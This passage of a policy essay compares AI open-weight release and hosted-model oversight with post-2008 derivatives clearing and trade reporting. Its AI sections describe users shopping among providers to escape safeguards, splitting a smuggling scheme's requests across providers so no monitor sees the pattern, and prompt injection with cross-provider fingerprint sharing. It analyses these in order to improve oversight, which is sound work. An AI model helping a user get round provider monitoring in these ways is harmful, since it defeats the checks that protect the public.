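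Moonshot relied partly on this second point. It said that it did not want its open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But people use those closed models through monitored channels, and the added risk of unobserved misuse depends on what they could already download. Moonshot had a better comparison in DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which by Moonshot's own count scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro therefore probably added little to what attackers could already get.

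If every developer reasons this way, however, the level of risk can keep rising even though no single release seems to matter much. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up over successive releases, and they want developers to review the total periodically.

### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes several levels of access to replace the choice between open and closed models. Most models would be fully open. Only researchers with verified credentials could download models above a defined safety threshold, much as UK Biobank and the American genetics database dbGaP vet scientists who want health data. Other researchers could experiment with a model in a sandbox, which would not let them download the weights. A model too dangerous for any of these tiers would not be released.

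Limited downloads are hard to enforce because one leak is enough. If *n* laboratories hold a copy and each has a probability *q* of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each of 20 laboratories has a 1% annual risk of an incident, the chance of at least one incident is about 18% a year. With 500 laboratories, it is more than 99%. Vetting lowers the risk at each laboratory, but a scheme broad enough to preserve the benefits of openness must include many laboratories.

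In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks the weights were on a public file-sharing network. Licence terms have not worked well either. Özcan and colleagues cite a report that Chinese researchers adapted a Llama model for military use, which its licence prohibited. A hidden fingerprint in each copy might reveal who leaked it and make laboratories more careful, but Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat such marks with some effort.

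A sandbox is a form of hosted access with looser limits for researchers. Its limits are much easier to enforce because the weights stay on someone else's servers, but this also brings back much of the dependence and loss of privacy that open weights avoid.

Staged release avoids some of these problems by leaving the irreversible step, publishing the weights, until last. Z.AI did this with its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Before the weights are out, a developer can watch how people use the model, give defenders time to repair the flaws it finds, and still decide not to publish.

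## How clearing reform moved derivatives into clearing houses

Before the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, banks could choose whether to clear a swap, much as AI developers now choose whether to publish a model's weights. Governments then made clearing mandatory for the most common contracts and raised the cost of uncleared trades. By 2017 most interest rate derivatives were cleared, although much of the shift began before the law required it.

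### What happens to a swap

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 648/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called EMIR, defines clearing as working out what each party owes on balance and making sure that cash or securities are available to cover it.

Bank A agrees to pay Bank B a fixed rate on $1 billion for five years and receive a floating rate. Bank B does not want to carry all of that risk, so it agrees to pay Bank C a fixed rate in a matching swap on $800 million. All three banks belong to the same clearing house and send it both swaps.

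The clearing house replaces each swap with two new contracts, a step called novation. Bank A now has a contract with the clearing house, and Bank B has the opposite one. The same happens to the swap between B and C. The clearing house's four contracts offset each other exactly, so it neither gains nor loses when interest rates change, as long as every member pays.

Bank B now receives the fixed rate on $1 billion and pays it on $800 million, both with the same counterparty. Netting reduces this to a position of $200 million. Had the swaps stayed uncleared, B might have owed money to A while waiting for money from C, and C's failure could have left B unable to pay. (Clearing only some of a bank's trades can also break up netting it already had.)

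Each member then deposits initial margin to cover losses that the clearing house might suffer if the member failed. If the margin is 2.5% of the net position, A deposits $25 million, B $5 million and C $20 million. Real clearing houses set the amount by estimating how far prices could move while they replace a failed member's trades. For swaps, they commonly assume that this takes five days and require enough to cover at least 99.5% of possible price movements, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Incentives to centrally clear over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives* (2018). The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, wrote this evaluation of the reforms with the main international standard setters.

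Variation margin covers losses that have already happened. If interest rates rise and the $1 billion swap gains $10 million in value for Bank A, the clearing house collects $2 million from B and $8 million from C and pays $10 million to A. Because it does this at least daily, losses do not build up over the life of the swap.

### When a member fails

Now suppose Bank C fails and interest rates jump by about a percentage point before the clearing house finds another bank to take over C's position. The clearing house owes Bank A another $45 million but collects only $9 million from Bank B, which leaves it $36 million short.

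C's initial margin covers the first $20 million, and its contribution to the default fund covers another $4 million. The clearing house then puts in $2 million of its own capital. The last $10 million comes from the default fund contributions of the surviving members, including A and B, which had no part in C's failure.

EU and British law fixes the order of the last two steps, which varies elsewhere. The British text of *Regulation (EU) No 648/2012*, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires the clearing house to spend its own dedicated resources before using the surviving members' contributions. It also forbids the clearing house from using the survivors' initial margin to cover C's losses, so Bank A's $25 million deposit is safe from those losses.

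Clearing house members may have to cover losses when another member defaults, so they have a reason to care who else joins and how much margin the clearing house requires. Customers of a hosted AI model don't share losses, so they have little reason to care who else has an account.

### From the G20 to national law

At their Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, G20 leaders agreed on trading and capital rules as well as clearing and reporting. Standardised contracts were to trade on exchanges or electronic platforms where appropriate, which would make prices easier to see. Banks were to hold more capital against uncleared trades, which would make those trades more expensive. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses without the bank defaulting on its debts. In Cannes in November 2011, the leaders added minimum margin requirements for uncleared trades.

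The United States wrote the main commitments into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Its derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), phased in the clearing mandate in three stages between March and September 2013, depending on the type of firm. The EU adopted EMIR in 2012, which covers clearing, reporting and risk management for uncleared trades, and dealt with platform trading in a separate law. The EU's clearing mandate for interest rate swaps took effect only in June 2016.

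By late 2018, the 11 jurisdictions with clearing mandates accounted for more than 95% of the market in interest rate derivatives, but not every contract traded there had to go through a clearing house. The mandates mostly covered standard interest rate contracts and credit default swaps on widely traded indices. A credit default swap pays out if a borrower defaults, and an index version covers a whole list of borrowers.

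Lawmakers had a practical reason to require clearing only for standard contracts. To replace Bank C's position, a clearing house needs a reliable price and someone willing to trade, and a contract tailored to one company's needs may have neither. Lawmakers also exempted some users, including many non-financial companies.

### The cost of staying outside

The margin rules for uncleared trades took effect for the largest firms in the United States, Canada and Japan in September 2016 and in the EU in February 2017. Regulators extended them to smaller firms over several years. Of the standards the Financial Stability Board evaluated, only these rules and the clearing mandates explicitly aimed to encourage clearing.

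The rules assume that replacing a failed counterparty's uncleared trades takes ten days rather than five. If price changes on different days are unrelated, the size of a typical movement grows with the square root of the number of days. Doubling the period therefore raises the margin by a factor of:

√(10 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.41

That is about 40% more margin for an uncleared trade, though the difference varies a good deal across actual portfolios. In a CFTC comparison cited by the Board, uncleared margin was on average 58% higher than clearing houses' basic charge, but only 16% higher than their full charge, which includes extra margin for risks such as unusually concentrated positions. For one portfolio, uncleared margin was little more than half of what the clearing house required.

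Margin is only part of the cost of a swap. The Board asked 21 of the largest dealers to price hypothetical trades in January 2018, and 20 replied. It combined their prices with the cost of funding margin and the fees for clearing. The table shows how much an uncleared dollar swap costs a fairly active client, on average, for every $100 that the same swap would cost if cleared.

| Collateral on the uncleared swap | Ten-year swap | Thirty-year swap |
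|---|---|---|
| Initial and variation margin, in cash | $130 | $149 |
| Variation margin only, paid daily | $65 | $73 |
| No collateral agreement | $140 | $192 |

Whether clearing saves a firm money depends mostly on initial margin. Firms that have to post it on uncleared trades save money by clearing, while those that only have to post variation margin save money by not clearing. Without any collateral agreement, uncleared swaps become expensive again because dealers charge for the risk that the client will fail.

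How often a client trades also matters, because clearing members usually charge a minimum annual fee. Leaving ten-year swaps uncleared with full margin would cost 30% more than clearing them for a client that trades 50 a month, but only 2% more for a client that trades one a month.

The dealers knew what the survey was for and may have slanted their answers. But data on euro swaps traded through German dealers support those answers, showing that trading costs for cleared swaps fell relative to those for uncleared swaps after the reforms took effect. Of 39 dealers that answered a separate questionnaire, 34 said that capital rules had also encouraged clearing by treating cleared trades more lightly.

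Ghamami and Glasserman's *Does OTC Derivatives Reform Incentivize Central Clearing?* (2016) found that the reforms did not necessarily make clearing cheaper, and that where they did, the reason might be that default funds were too small. In the three-bank example, the clearing house could attract business by asking for smaller contributions to its default fund, but it would then have less money when Bank C failed.

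Many firms still trade derivatives outside clearing houses despite the new costs of doing so. At the end of 2025, large market participants held $524.7 billion of initial margin on uncleared derivatives, according to ISDA. Clearing houses required $423.5 billion for interest rate derivatives and credit default swaps. The two sums cover different ranges of products, but they show that uncleared trading continues on a large scale.

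Governments have imposed no comparable charge on running open-weight models, and one would be harder to collect. Regulators already supervise the large dealers that are on one side of a great many swaps, so a rule for dealers changes what their clients pay. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home needs no such intermediary. Hosting companies are the nearest equivalent, but a charge on them would reach only their customers.

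### How much of the market is cleared

At the end of 2025, clearing houses were the counterparty to 78.8% of interest rate derivatives and 70.2% of credit default swaps, measured by notional amount. These figures overstate how much of the market is cleared because novation turns each cleared trade into two.

Suppose dealers agree to two swaps of $100 million each and clear only one. Both dealers report the uncleared swap, but BIS removes the duplicate, so it appears in the statistics as $100 million. The cleared swap appears as two contracts with the clearing house, worth $200 million in total. The clearing house's share therefore looks like $200 million out of $300 million, or 67%, even though the dealers cleared only half of their trades.

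ISDA corrects for this by halving the clearing house's contracts, both in the amount cleared and in the total. If *c* is the clearing houses' share of the reported notional amount, the adjusted share is:

(*c* ÷ 2) ÷ (1 − *c* ÷ 2)

In the example, *c* is two-thirds and the result is one-half, as it should be. For interest rate derivatives at the end of 2025, the calculation is:

(0.788 ÷ 2) ÷ (1 − 0.788 ÷ 2) = 0.394 ÷ 0.606 ≈ 65%

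ISDA estimates that 64.9% of interest rate derivatives and 54.0% of credit default swaps are cleared. It describes these as minimum estimates because it halves cleared amounts to correct for double counting, and not every cleared trade is counted twice. If a dealer clears a swap with a pension fund, for example, the statistics may include only the dealer's contract, so halving it removes too much. The true share for interest rate derivatives is probably between 65% and 79%.

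The Financial Stability Board found in its evaluation that the cleared share of interest rate derivatives rose from 24% in 2009 to 62% in 2017. Those figures already include the adjustment, so they should be compared with the adjusted 2025 share of 64.9%, not the unadjusted 78.8%. The table gives both measures, with the unadjusted shares before 2025 calculated by reversing the formula.

| Year | Unadjusted share | Adjusted share |
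|---|---|---|
| 2009 | about 39% | 24% |
| 2017 | about 77% | 62% |
| 2024 | about 76% | 61.6% |
| 2025 | 78.8% | 64.9% |

On a consistent measure, the cleared share has grown by about three percentage points since 2017, all of them in the last year. Comparing 62% with 78.8% overstates the growth at 17 points. Even the three-point increase may partly reflect a change in the data. The regular figures come from dealers in 12 countries, but BIS's *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* drew on a wider group from a survey held every three years, and ISDA notes that the figures for the end of 2025 also include the wider group. The starting point is uncertain too, because BIS had no direct count of cleared interest rate derivatives before mid-2016 and estimated earlier amounts from the growth of one large clearing service, LCH's SwapClear. Still, the share clearly more than doubled by 2017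 and has changed little since.

Credit default swaps took longer. Their adjusted share was about 5% in 2009, 38% in early 2018 and 54.0% at the end of 2025.

The cleared share of the notional amount can stay flat even if firms keep moving trades into clearing houses. Cleared contracts have standard terms and a common counterparty, so offsetting ones are easier to cancel, a process called compression. Bank B could replace offsetting contracts for $1 billion and $800 million with a single one for $200 million. Its risk would stay the same, but cleared notional would fall by $1.6 billion.

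Firms often clear a larger share of new trades than of outstanding ones. In the United States, they cleared 88% of the notional amount of interest rate derivatives traded in 2017, according to ISDA's *Actual Cleared Volumes vs. Mandated Cleared Volumes* (2018). Besides compression, the gap reflects old contracts that predate the mandates and can last for decades. The global figures also include markets where firms clear less.

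Statisticians can calculate the share of derivatives that is cleared because dealers report their uncleared trades. Nobody can calculate, even roughly, the share of AI use that goes through monitored APIs, because nobody reports local runs of open-weight models.

### Mandated and voluntary clearing

The amount of cleared interest rate swaps rose from slightly over $100 trillion at the end of 2007 to nearly $300 trillion in June 2011, according to an ISDA statement in A-Team Insight's *ISDA Marks First Anniversary of Dodd-Frank Act* (2011). These amounts are unadjusted, but the growth is large, and it came before the world's first clearing mandates took effect in November 2012. Dealers already had good reasons to clear, especially netting, but by 2011 they were also working with regulators on reform and knew that a legal duty was coming, so some of this growth happened under official pressure.

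Clients moved to clearing later than dealers did. For a common type of euro swap traded through German dealers, 90% of new trades between dealers were going to a clearing house by mid-2015, a year before the EU's mandate began, but only 20% of dealers' trades with clients were. Two years later, as the mandate reached more clients, the client share was above 70%. This is some of the best evidence that the mandate changed behaviour, although the margin rules arrived in the same period and probably contributed.

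ISDA compared what US firms cleared with what they had to clear, measured by the notional amount of new interest rate trades.

| Year | Cleared | In products under the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 77% | 73% |
| 2015 | 78% | 73% |
| 2016 | 84% | 77% |
| 2017 | 88% | 85% |

In 2017, firms cleared $169.3 trillion, of which $164.7 trillion was in products under the mandate. By this count, only about 3% of clearing was voluntary. The true share was higher, because ISDA could not identify exempt firms and treated every trade in a covered product as mandatory. Many firms would also have cleared some of these trades without a mandate. When the CFTC extended its mandate at the end of 2016, it added Canadian and Australian dollar swaps that firms were already clearing in large amounts, so ISDA counted trades as mandatory in 2017 that it would have counted as voluntary a year earlier.

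Costs led US firms to clear inflation swaps even though no rule required it. The cleared amount rose from $30 billion in 2015 to $0.7 trillion in 2017, when it made up about 80% of trading in these swaps. In worldwide data from clearing houses, the steepest growth began around September 2016, when the first margin rules for uncleared trades took effect. Firms that already cleared their interest rate swaps could also save on margin by moving related trades to the same clearing house.

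The evidence does not show exactly how much clearing was mandated and how much was voluntary. Large dealers moved much of their business early, many clients waited until the law applied to them, and the margin rules helped to bring in products that no mandate covered. Dealers, clients, clearing members and clearing houses all ranked the mandate as the main reason for the growth in cleared volumes between 2012 and 2017.

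It is less certain whether firms still needed the mandate by then. The Board asked them what they would do if the mandate were removed and the other reforms stayed. Dealers were evenly split, with 28% expecting to clear less and 28% expecting to clear more, while 25% of clients expected to clear less and 16% expected to clear more.

One large asset manager said it would probably clear less without the mandate, but valued having so many other firms in the same market to trade with. Clearing became more attractive to each firm as others joined. A rule that sent AI users to monitored services would have less of this effect, since a person who asks a model for help with a letter gains little from other people using the same provider.

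## When a central clearing house lowers risk and when it raises it

Moving only some trades into a clearing house can leave dealers more exposed to one another's failure. Two dealers that trade several kinds of derivative with each other normally net across all of them. When one kind moves to a clearing house, they can no longer net it against the others, and their total exposure falls only if they can net it against enough trades with other members.

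*Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (Duffie and Zhu, 2009) shows when the gain exceeds the loss. Duffie and Zhu, two economists at Stanford, wrote the first draft in February 2009, while regulators were pressing dealers to set up a clearing house for credit default swaps.

### Two dealers and a circle

In one of their examples, Dealer B owes Dealer A $100 million on credit default swaps, and A owes B $150 million on interest rate swaps. If A fails, B loses at most $50 million before counting collateral, because it can subtract what it owes A. If a clearing house takes over only the credit default swaps, B owes the $100 million to the clearing house and can no longer subtract it from A's debt, so A's failure could cost B the full $150 million.

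Clearing lowers risk when debts run in a circle. Suppose dealer B owes dealer A $100 million, C owes B $100 million and A owes C $100 million, all on the same credit default swap. No two dealers owe each other anything they can net, and any one failure could cost another dealer $100 million. If all three contracts go to one clearing house, each dealer owes the clearing house $100 million and is owed the same amount by it, so the debts cancel out.

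### How many dealers it takes

To weigh these effects, Duffie and Zhu model *N* dealers that all trade with one another in *K* classes of derivative, such as interest rates, currencies and shares. In each class, the balance between two dealers is random and follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. The spread is the same for every class and pair, and each balance is independent of the others.

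A dealer's exposure to another is whatever the other owes it, or zero if the debt runs the other way. Call the average exposure in a single class one unit. When two dealers net *K* unrelated classes, some gains cancel some losses, so their average exposure is √*K* units and not *K*. (The same square-root rule made ten-day margin about 1.41 times five-day margin.) Each dealer has *N* − 1 counterparties, so without clearing its total exposure is:

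(*N* − 1)√*K*

If one class moves to a clearing house, the dealer nets the remaining *K* − 1 classes with each counterparty and nets the cleared class across all *N* − 1 of them at once:

(*N* − 1)√(*K* − 1) + √(*N* − 1)

Clearing helps if the second total is smaller. Dividing both by *N* − 1 and rearranging gives:

√*K* − √(*K* − 1) > 1 ÷ √(*N* − 1)

At the break-even point the two sides are equal. Since √*K* − √(*K* − 1) multiplied by √*K* + √(*K* − 1) is always 1, the sum of the two roots must then be √(*N* − 1). Adding the difference to the sum gives 2√*K* = *N* ÷ √(*N* − 1), and squaring gives the condition for clearing to lower exposure:

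*K* < *N*² ÷ (4(*N* − 1))

With two classes, clearing one of them helps only if there are at least 7 dealers. With four classes, it takes at least 15. The margins around these thresholds are thin:

| Classes | Dealers | Exposure without clearing | Exposure with one class cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7.07 | 7.24 |
| 2 | 7 | 8.49 | 8.45 |
| 4 | 14 | 26.00 | 26.12 |
| 4 | 15 | 28.00 | 27.99 |

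Real classes differ in size. Let *R* be the average exposure between two dealers in the class that would move, divided by their average exposure in all the other classes combined. Clearing then helps only if:

*R* > 2√(*N* − 1) ÷ (*N* − 2)

Eight dealers were working with the exchange company ICE on a clearing house for credit default swaps. The threshold is 88% for eight dealers and 41.7% for 26. Duffie and Zhu used BIS figures for June 2008 to estimate the actual ratio for credit default swaps at about 32%. By their formula, clearing these swaps separately would have needed a little over 40 dealers to lower risk, though the draft gives about 36. The same rough method gives a ratio of about 1.8 for interest rate derivatives, for which four dealers would be enough. They therefore did not object to a separate clearing house for interest rate swaps, many of which dealers were already clearing.

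### One clearing house or several

By March 2009 there were two American and five European proposals for clearing credit default swaps. Splitting the same contracts between clearing houses reduces netting. In the circle of three, suppose the contract between A and B is cleared in New York and the other two in London. The New York clearing house owes A $100 million and A owes the London clearing house $100 million, but A cannot offset the two debts.

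Duffie and Zhu compared a single clearing house with two that each served half of the dealers. Whenever the single one lowered average exposure, it left exposure lower than the two did. In the version published in 2011, they add that clearing different classes of derivatives in separate clearing houses always produces more exposure than clearing them together.

Netting therefore works best with one very large clearing house, but that also concentrates risk. With 10 dealers and five classes, each dealer's exposure to the clearing house is 3 units (√9), 1.5 times its exposure of 2 units (√4) to any other dealer. Clearing also raises total exposure from 20.1 units to 21. With 20 dealers, clearing lowers the total very slightly, but exposure to the clearing house is 2.2 times exposure to any other dealer.

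How much the concentration matters depends on how safe the clearing house is, which the model leaves out. Duffie and Zhu count a dollar owed by a clearing house the same as a dollar owed by a dealer, although a well-funded clearing house is less likely to fail and would do more harm if it did. They also ignore chains of defaults, in which one dealer's failure brings down the next, and they call the model too simple to estimate reliably how much clearing changes risk. The model is useful for showing that central clearing can either lower or raise risk.

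### Unequal risks and lopsided markets

The thresholds are highly sensitive to the assumptions. Cont and Kokholm (2013), in *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives*, used market values from June 2010, when credit default swaps made up a much smaller part of the market. On the original assumptions, clearing these swaps separately would have needed an unrealistic 461 members to lower risk. If the swaps are three times as risky for their size as other derivatives, the number falls to 54. If balances in different classes also have a correlation of 10%, it falls to 17. If the swaps are instead twice as risky and the correlation is 20%, the number is 11.

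Correlation matters because netting across classes works only when gains in one class tend to offset losses in another. If a counterparty that owes a dealer money on swaps usually owes it money on credit contracts too, the dealer loses little by netting the two separately. But Duffie and Zhu suspected that dealers may choose trades that offset their existing positions with a counterparty that might default. That would make the correlation negative and clearing less useful.

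Cont and Kokholm also simulated a market of 20 dealers, using the actual holdings of the ten largest American ones and adding ten identical European dealers. They assumed the dealers would clear 90% of interest rate swaps and 85% of credit default swaps. The table shows total expected exposure on a scale where no clearing is 100, assuming no correlation between classes.

| What the dealers clear | Expected exposure |
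|---|---|
| Interest rate swaps only | 74 |
| Credit default swaps only | 102 |
| Both, in separate clearing houses | 64 |
| Both, in the same clearing house | 56 |

Cont and Kokholm agree with Duffie and Zhu that clearing credit default swaps alone does almost nothing to reduce exposure. The two papers disagree about adding credit default swaps after interest rate swaps have already moved to central clearing, which was closer to the real situation in 2010. Cont and Kokholm found this clearly worthwhile. Like Duffie and Zhu, they found that a single clearing house for everything reduced exposure most, but they warned that it would concentrate both financial and operational risk.

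These simulations still assume that every dealer trades with every other. *Does Central Clearing Reduce Counterparty Risk in Realistic Financial Networks?* (Garratt and Zimmerman, 2015) instead considers networks in which a few firms have many trading partners and most have few. Under the earlier formula, clearing one of two classes reduces the exposure of a firm with 30 trading partners from 42.4 units to 35.5. It increases the exposure of a firm with only two partners from 2.8 units to 3.4, because that firm has so little to net at the clearing house.

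Garratt and Zimmerman found that centrally clearing a single class of derivatives raises average exposure, however large the market grows, in networks where newcomers tend to link to firms that already have many partners. In networks with a distinct core of dealers, it lowers the average only with more than 93 members, under settings they considered representative. Clearing may still make exposures less variable when it raises the average, but with 29 members or fewer it increases both the average and the variability. A regulator that fears extreme losses more than dealers do might reasonably accept a higher average in return for less variation.

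### Who pays when a member fails

A pension fund whose swaps all gain when interest rates fall has no offsetting positions to net at a clearing house. *Pitfalls of Central Clearing in the Presence of Systematic Risk* (Kubitza, Pelizzon and Getmansky Sherman, 2019) studies firms like this during shocks that move the whole market. It also includes the sharing of losses among surviving members, which the other models omit.

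They found that adding members does not always solve the problem. In every market state they modelled, at least one kind of participant faced more counterparty risk with clearing than without it, even when a single clearing house handled all derivatives. Dealers whose positions largely offset one another did best during extreme shocks. Clearing houses usually divide a loss according to each member's net risk, so a dealer with large but balanced positions pays much less than a firm with one-sided positions.

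Their later paper, *Loss Sharing in Central Clearinghouses* (2024), shows that the rules could spread the benefit more evenly if they also counted members' gross positions. But a profit-seeking clearing house may prefer the present rules, because balanced dealers gain most from them and will pay higher fees. Many firms with one-sided positions avoid the problem by using client clearing, which shields them from most of the shared losses, as Kubitza and colleagues note.

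Pirrong (2009), in *The Economics of Clearing in Derivatives Markets*, questioned whether netting reduces total losses. In his example, a failed dealer owes $1 billion on some derivatives and is owed $500 million on others. It also has $700 million of other assets and owes $1 billion to ordinary lenders. Without netting, it has $1.2 billion to pay debts of $2 billion, so its derivatives counterparties and its lenders each lose $400 million. With netting, it has $700 million to pay debts of $1.5 billion, so the counterparties lose $267 million and the lenders lose $533 million. Total losses are $800 million either way, but netting moves $133 million of them from the counterparties to the lenders.

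*Clearinghouses and the Rapid Resolution of Bankrupt Financial Firms*, by the law professor Richard Squire, stresses that netting through a clearing house gets money to creditors sooner. Whether shifting losses from dealers to other lenders makes the financial system safer depends on who those lenders are. Ordinary investors may absorb the loss, but if the lenders are banks, clearing could save the dealers and cause those banks to fail. Roe (2013), a law professor at Harvard, considered it uncertain whether clearing houses raise or lower the risk to the whole system.

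### Who knows the risk

Pirrong's other objection is that a clearing house may understand the risks less well than dealers do. A dealer that makes money from complicated credit derivatives has more reason to build the best model of their risks than a clearing house, which does not trade. If the clearing house asks for too little margin on some contract, dealers that notice will trade more of it, and the clearing house will take on more of the risks it has underestimated.

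A clearing house may also misjudge how risky its members are. Pirrong wrote that clearing houses usually asked for the same margin on the same positions, even if one member was much closer to failure than another. In a private trade, a dealer can demand more collateral from a counterparty it distrusts. Sharing losses also gives members less reason to investigate one another, because each would pay the full cost of investigating and get only part of the benefit.

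Pirrong thought that many dealers watching one another might judge risk better than a single clearing house. Each dealer has an imperfect view, but several imperfect views are more accurate than one if something combines them. He suggested that the price of insurance against a dealer's default combined these views, because anyone with an opinion about the dealer could trade on it.

He wrote this in January 2009, after private monitoring had failed to prevent the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the rescue of AIG. He acknowledged that some dealers' models had "failed miserably", and argued only that a clearing house would have known even less. For highly customised contracts he was probably right. Most of AIG's credit default swaps were too unusual to clear, as Duffie points out in Stanford GSB's *Credit Default Swap Clearing Plan Won't Work*. His objection is much weaker for ordinary interest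 rate swaps, which have reliable prices and make up most of what clearing houses handle.

Pirrong also distinguished informing regulators from reallocating losses, which advocates of clearing tended to conflate. Regulators wanted to see dealers' positions, and he agreed that this would be useful, but they could see every trade through a central data hub without changing who bore the losses.

### What carries over to AI

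Duffie and Zhu's formula cannot show how many AI users would justify a central provider, because it depends on debts cancelling each other out, which harms do not do. If one customer uses a hosted model to steal a hospital's records and another uses it to repair the hospital's software, the records are still stolen. Hosted AI also has no counterpart to a pension fund paying for another member's failure.

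Pirrong's point about underpriced risk has a closer parallel in API access. Just as a clearing house that asks for too little margin attracts the riskiest trades, a provider with weak safeguards may attract the people whom others have turned away. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, warns in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that people stopped by one model's safeguards could shop around for a more helpful one. A clearing house that makes this mistake loses money when a member defaults, whereas a provider may earn fees from its new customers and never learn what they did.

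The result about splitting also carries over in a weaker form. When activity is divided among channels, each overseer sees only part of it. To take an example with invented numbers, a smuggling scheme like the one run by the procurement manager in Moscow needs twelve requests, each harmless on its own, and an analyst would recognise it after seeing any five. A single provider that received all twelve could recognise the scheme, but if the manager spread them evenly over three providers, each would see only four and none would recognise it.

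Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, argue that a provider should combine a user's separate conversations for this reason, but it cannot combine them with conversations at another company. This problem is worse than in derivatives because dealers lose netting by accident when their trades end up in different clearing houses, while someone with bad intentions can divide work between providers on purpose.

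### Sharing warnings between providers

Dealers need a common counterparty to net their trades, but AI providers can recover some of the lost visibility without merging, by comparing what they know. How much they recover depends on what they share.

Warnings work best against someone who tries the same thing in several places. Suppose each provider has a 30% chance of noticing a particular fraud and their chances are independent. By the time the fraudster has tried three, the chance that at least one has noticed is:

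1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

This is Pirrong's case for having many monitors. The other two providers benefit only if the one that noticed tells them, and the true figure would be lower if the providers' classifiers shared blind spots.

Anthropic already shares some findings with other labs, and some proposals would make this routine. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where AI developers and data centre operators would exchange incident reports and early warnings. The government would contribute what it knows about the groups behind attacks.

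Privacy rules may stop companies from sharing users' text. *BinaryShield* (2025) describes a workaround for prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text intended to make an AI system ignore its instructions. When one service detects an attack, it shares a coded fingerprint of the text, which other services can compare with their own traffic without seeing the original. A similar method might have helped with the influence operations that reused political doctrine almost word for word.

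Neither approach would catch the smuggling scheme in the example. A provider has to notice something before it can warn anyone, and each of the three providers saw only four harmless requests. To find the scheme, at least two providers would have to pool their records before either suspected the manager, which would give them at least eight requests to examine.

Derivatives regulators took this step when they required firms to report every trade, suspicious or not, as Pirrong's data hub would have done. The same step would be far more intrusive for AI, because conversations reveal much more than swap reports. To find twelve harmless-looking requests, providers would have to pool records on a very large number of innocent people, and a mistaken suspicion at one company could follow a customer to all the others. Even then, the pool would omit any step the manager ran on a downloaded model.

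## What reported trades and provider logs show to overseers

A bank in the European Union that agrees a swap must report it to a trade repository by the end of the next business day, whether or not the swap goes to a clearing house. AI providers have no such duty to report their customers' ordinary requests, in the EU or in any US state. Regulators therefore know much more about derivatives trading than about the use of hosted AI, although a provider's logs contain far more detail than any trade report.

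### Who sees what

| Audience | Derivatives | Hosted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the channel | A clearing house sees its members' positions and margin, but only for trades it clears | A provider sees requests, answers and account details, for as long as it keeps them |
| Regulator | Individual trades, cleared and uncleared | Reports of serious incidents, some risk assessments and whatever else it has the power to demand |
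| Public | Market totals, and the prices and sizes of some trades, sometimes after a delay | Safety documents, and threat reports whose contents the provider chooses |

Only the operator of a central channel automatically sees what passes through it. Lawmakers have to decide separately what regulators and the public receive. For derivatives, they did this through reporting rules, which were a separate reform from the clearing mandates.

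Regulators make heavy use of the reports on uncleared trades. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, used them to propose new thresholds for deciding which firms must clear, according to its *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026). National regulators use them to check whether firms exchange margin on these trades, and looked at the data almost every day during the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023. Regulators could do all of this even if no swaps were centrally cleared.

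Most of the improvement in what regulators can see came from the duty to report trades, which weakens the claim that a central channel lets overseers see more. Clearing does make some of the data easier to use, because a clearing house can supply a consistent record of all the trades it clears.

ESMA, the EU's banking and insurance authorities and its systemic risk board can see all the trade reports. The energy regulator sees only contracts based on energy or emission allowances, and central banks see mainly positions in their own currency and trades involving government debt. An AI reporting scheme could divide access similarly, with a health agency receiving reports about biology and a cybersecurity agency receiving reports about hacking.

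### How reliable the trade reports are

In the EU, both parties normally have to report a trade, and the repositories try to pair the two reports. Suppose Bank A reports a $1 billion swap with Bank B, but the repositories find no matching report from Bank B. The regulator still knows about the swap but cannot tell whether B forgot to report it, gave it a different reference number or thinks it has ended. If each bank independently misses one trade in ten, the combined reports miss only one in a hundred.

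For years, many derivatives reports had no matching report from the other party to the trade. In its first review of the data, ESMA (2021) found that about 47% of open derivatives in the EU, or some 20 million contracts, were unpaired in early 2021. It also estimated that firms had failed to report between 3.2 and 3.7 million open contracts on any given date in 2020. For 2021 as a whole, ESMA counted about 5 million unpaired contracts, but this figure includes only contracts that the repositories could be expected to reconcile, so the change in what ESMA counted may explain part of the apparent improvement.

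New reporting rules that took effect in April 2024 introduced a single file format for the whole reporting chain and standard codes to identify products. ESMA found that repositories at first rejected about 20% of incoming records, and that firms had to rewrite their reports on 12 million existing contracts. The rejection rate later fell to between 1% and 2.5%, and the quality of the accepted reports improved steadily.

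| Share of open derivatives with this problem | Mid-2024 | End of 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two parties report different numbers of trades | 34% | 21% | about 10–12% |
| The two parties report different numbers of positions | 55% | 22% | about 10–12% |
| The valuation is out of date | about 25% | 16% | under 5% |
| The end date is missing or implausible | about 11% | just over 10% | about 2% |

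The share of unpaired reports fell from about 30% in mid-2024 to between 10% and 12% at the end of 2025. Pairing shows only that both reports exist. The two banks may still disagree about the price or the notional amount. ESMA monitors such disagreements, but its 2026 report gives no rate for them.

Missing valuations have been harder to eliminate. More than 25% of open derivatives lacked one in the second quarter of 2025, and about 10% still did late in the year. Without a current valuation, a regulator can see that two banks have a swap but not who is losing money on it, which is what regulators most need to know in a crisis.

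All these rates count records, so a missing report on a farmer's small hedge affects them as much as one on a billion-dollar swap. They do not show how much of the market's risk overseers cannot see because of faulty reports. ESMA acknowledges that missing valuations are still too common and says poor data remains "a significant impediment" to the European Central Bank's efforts to make full use of the reports.

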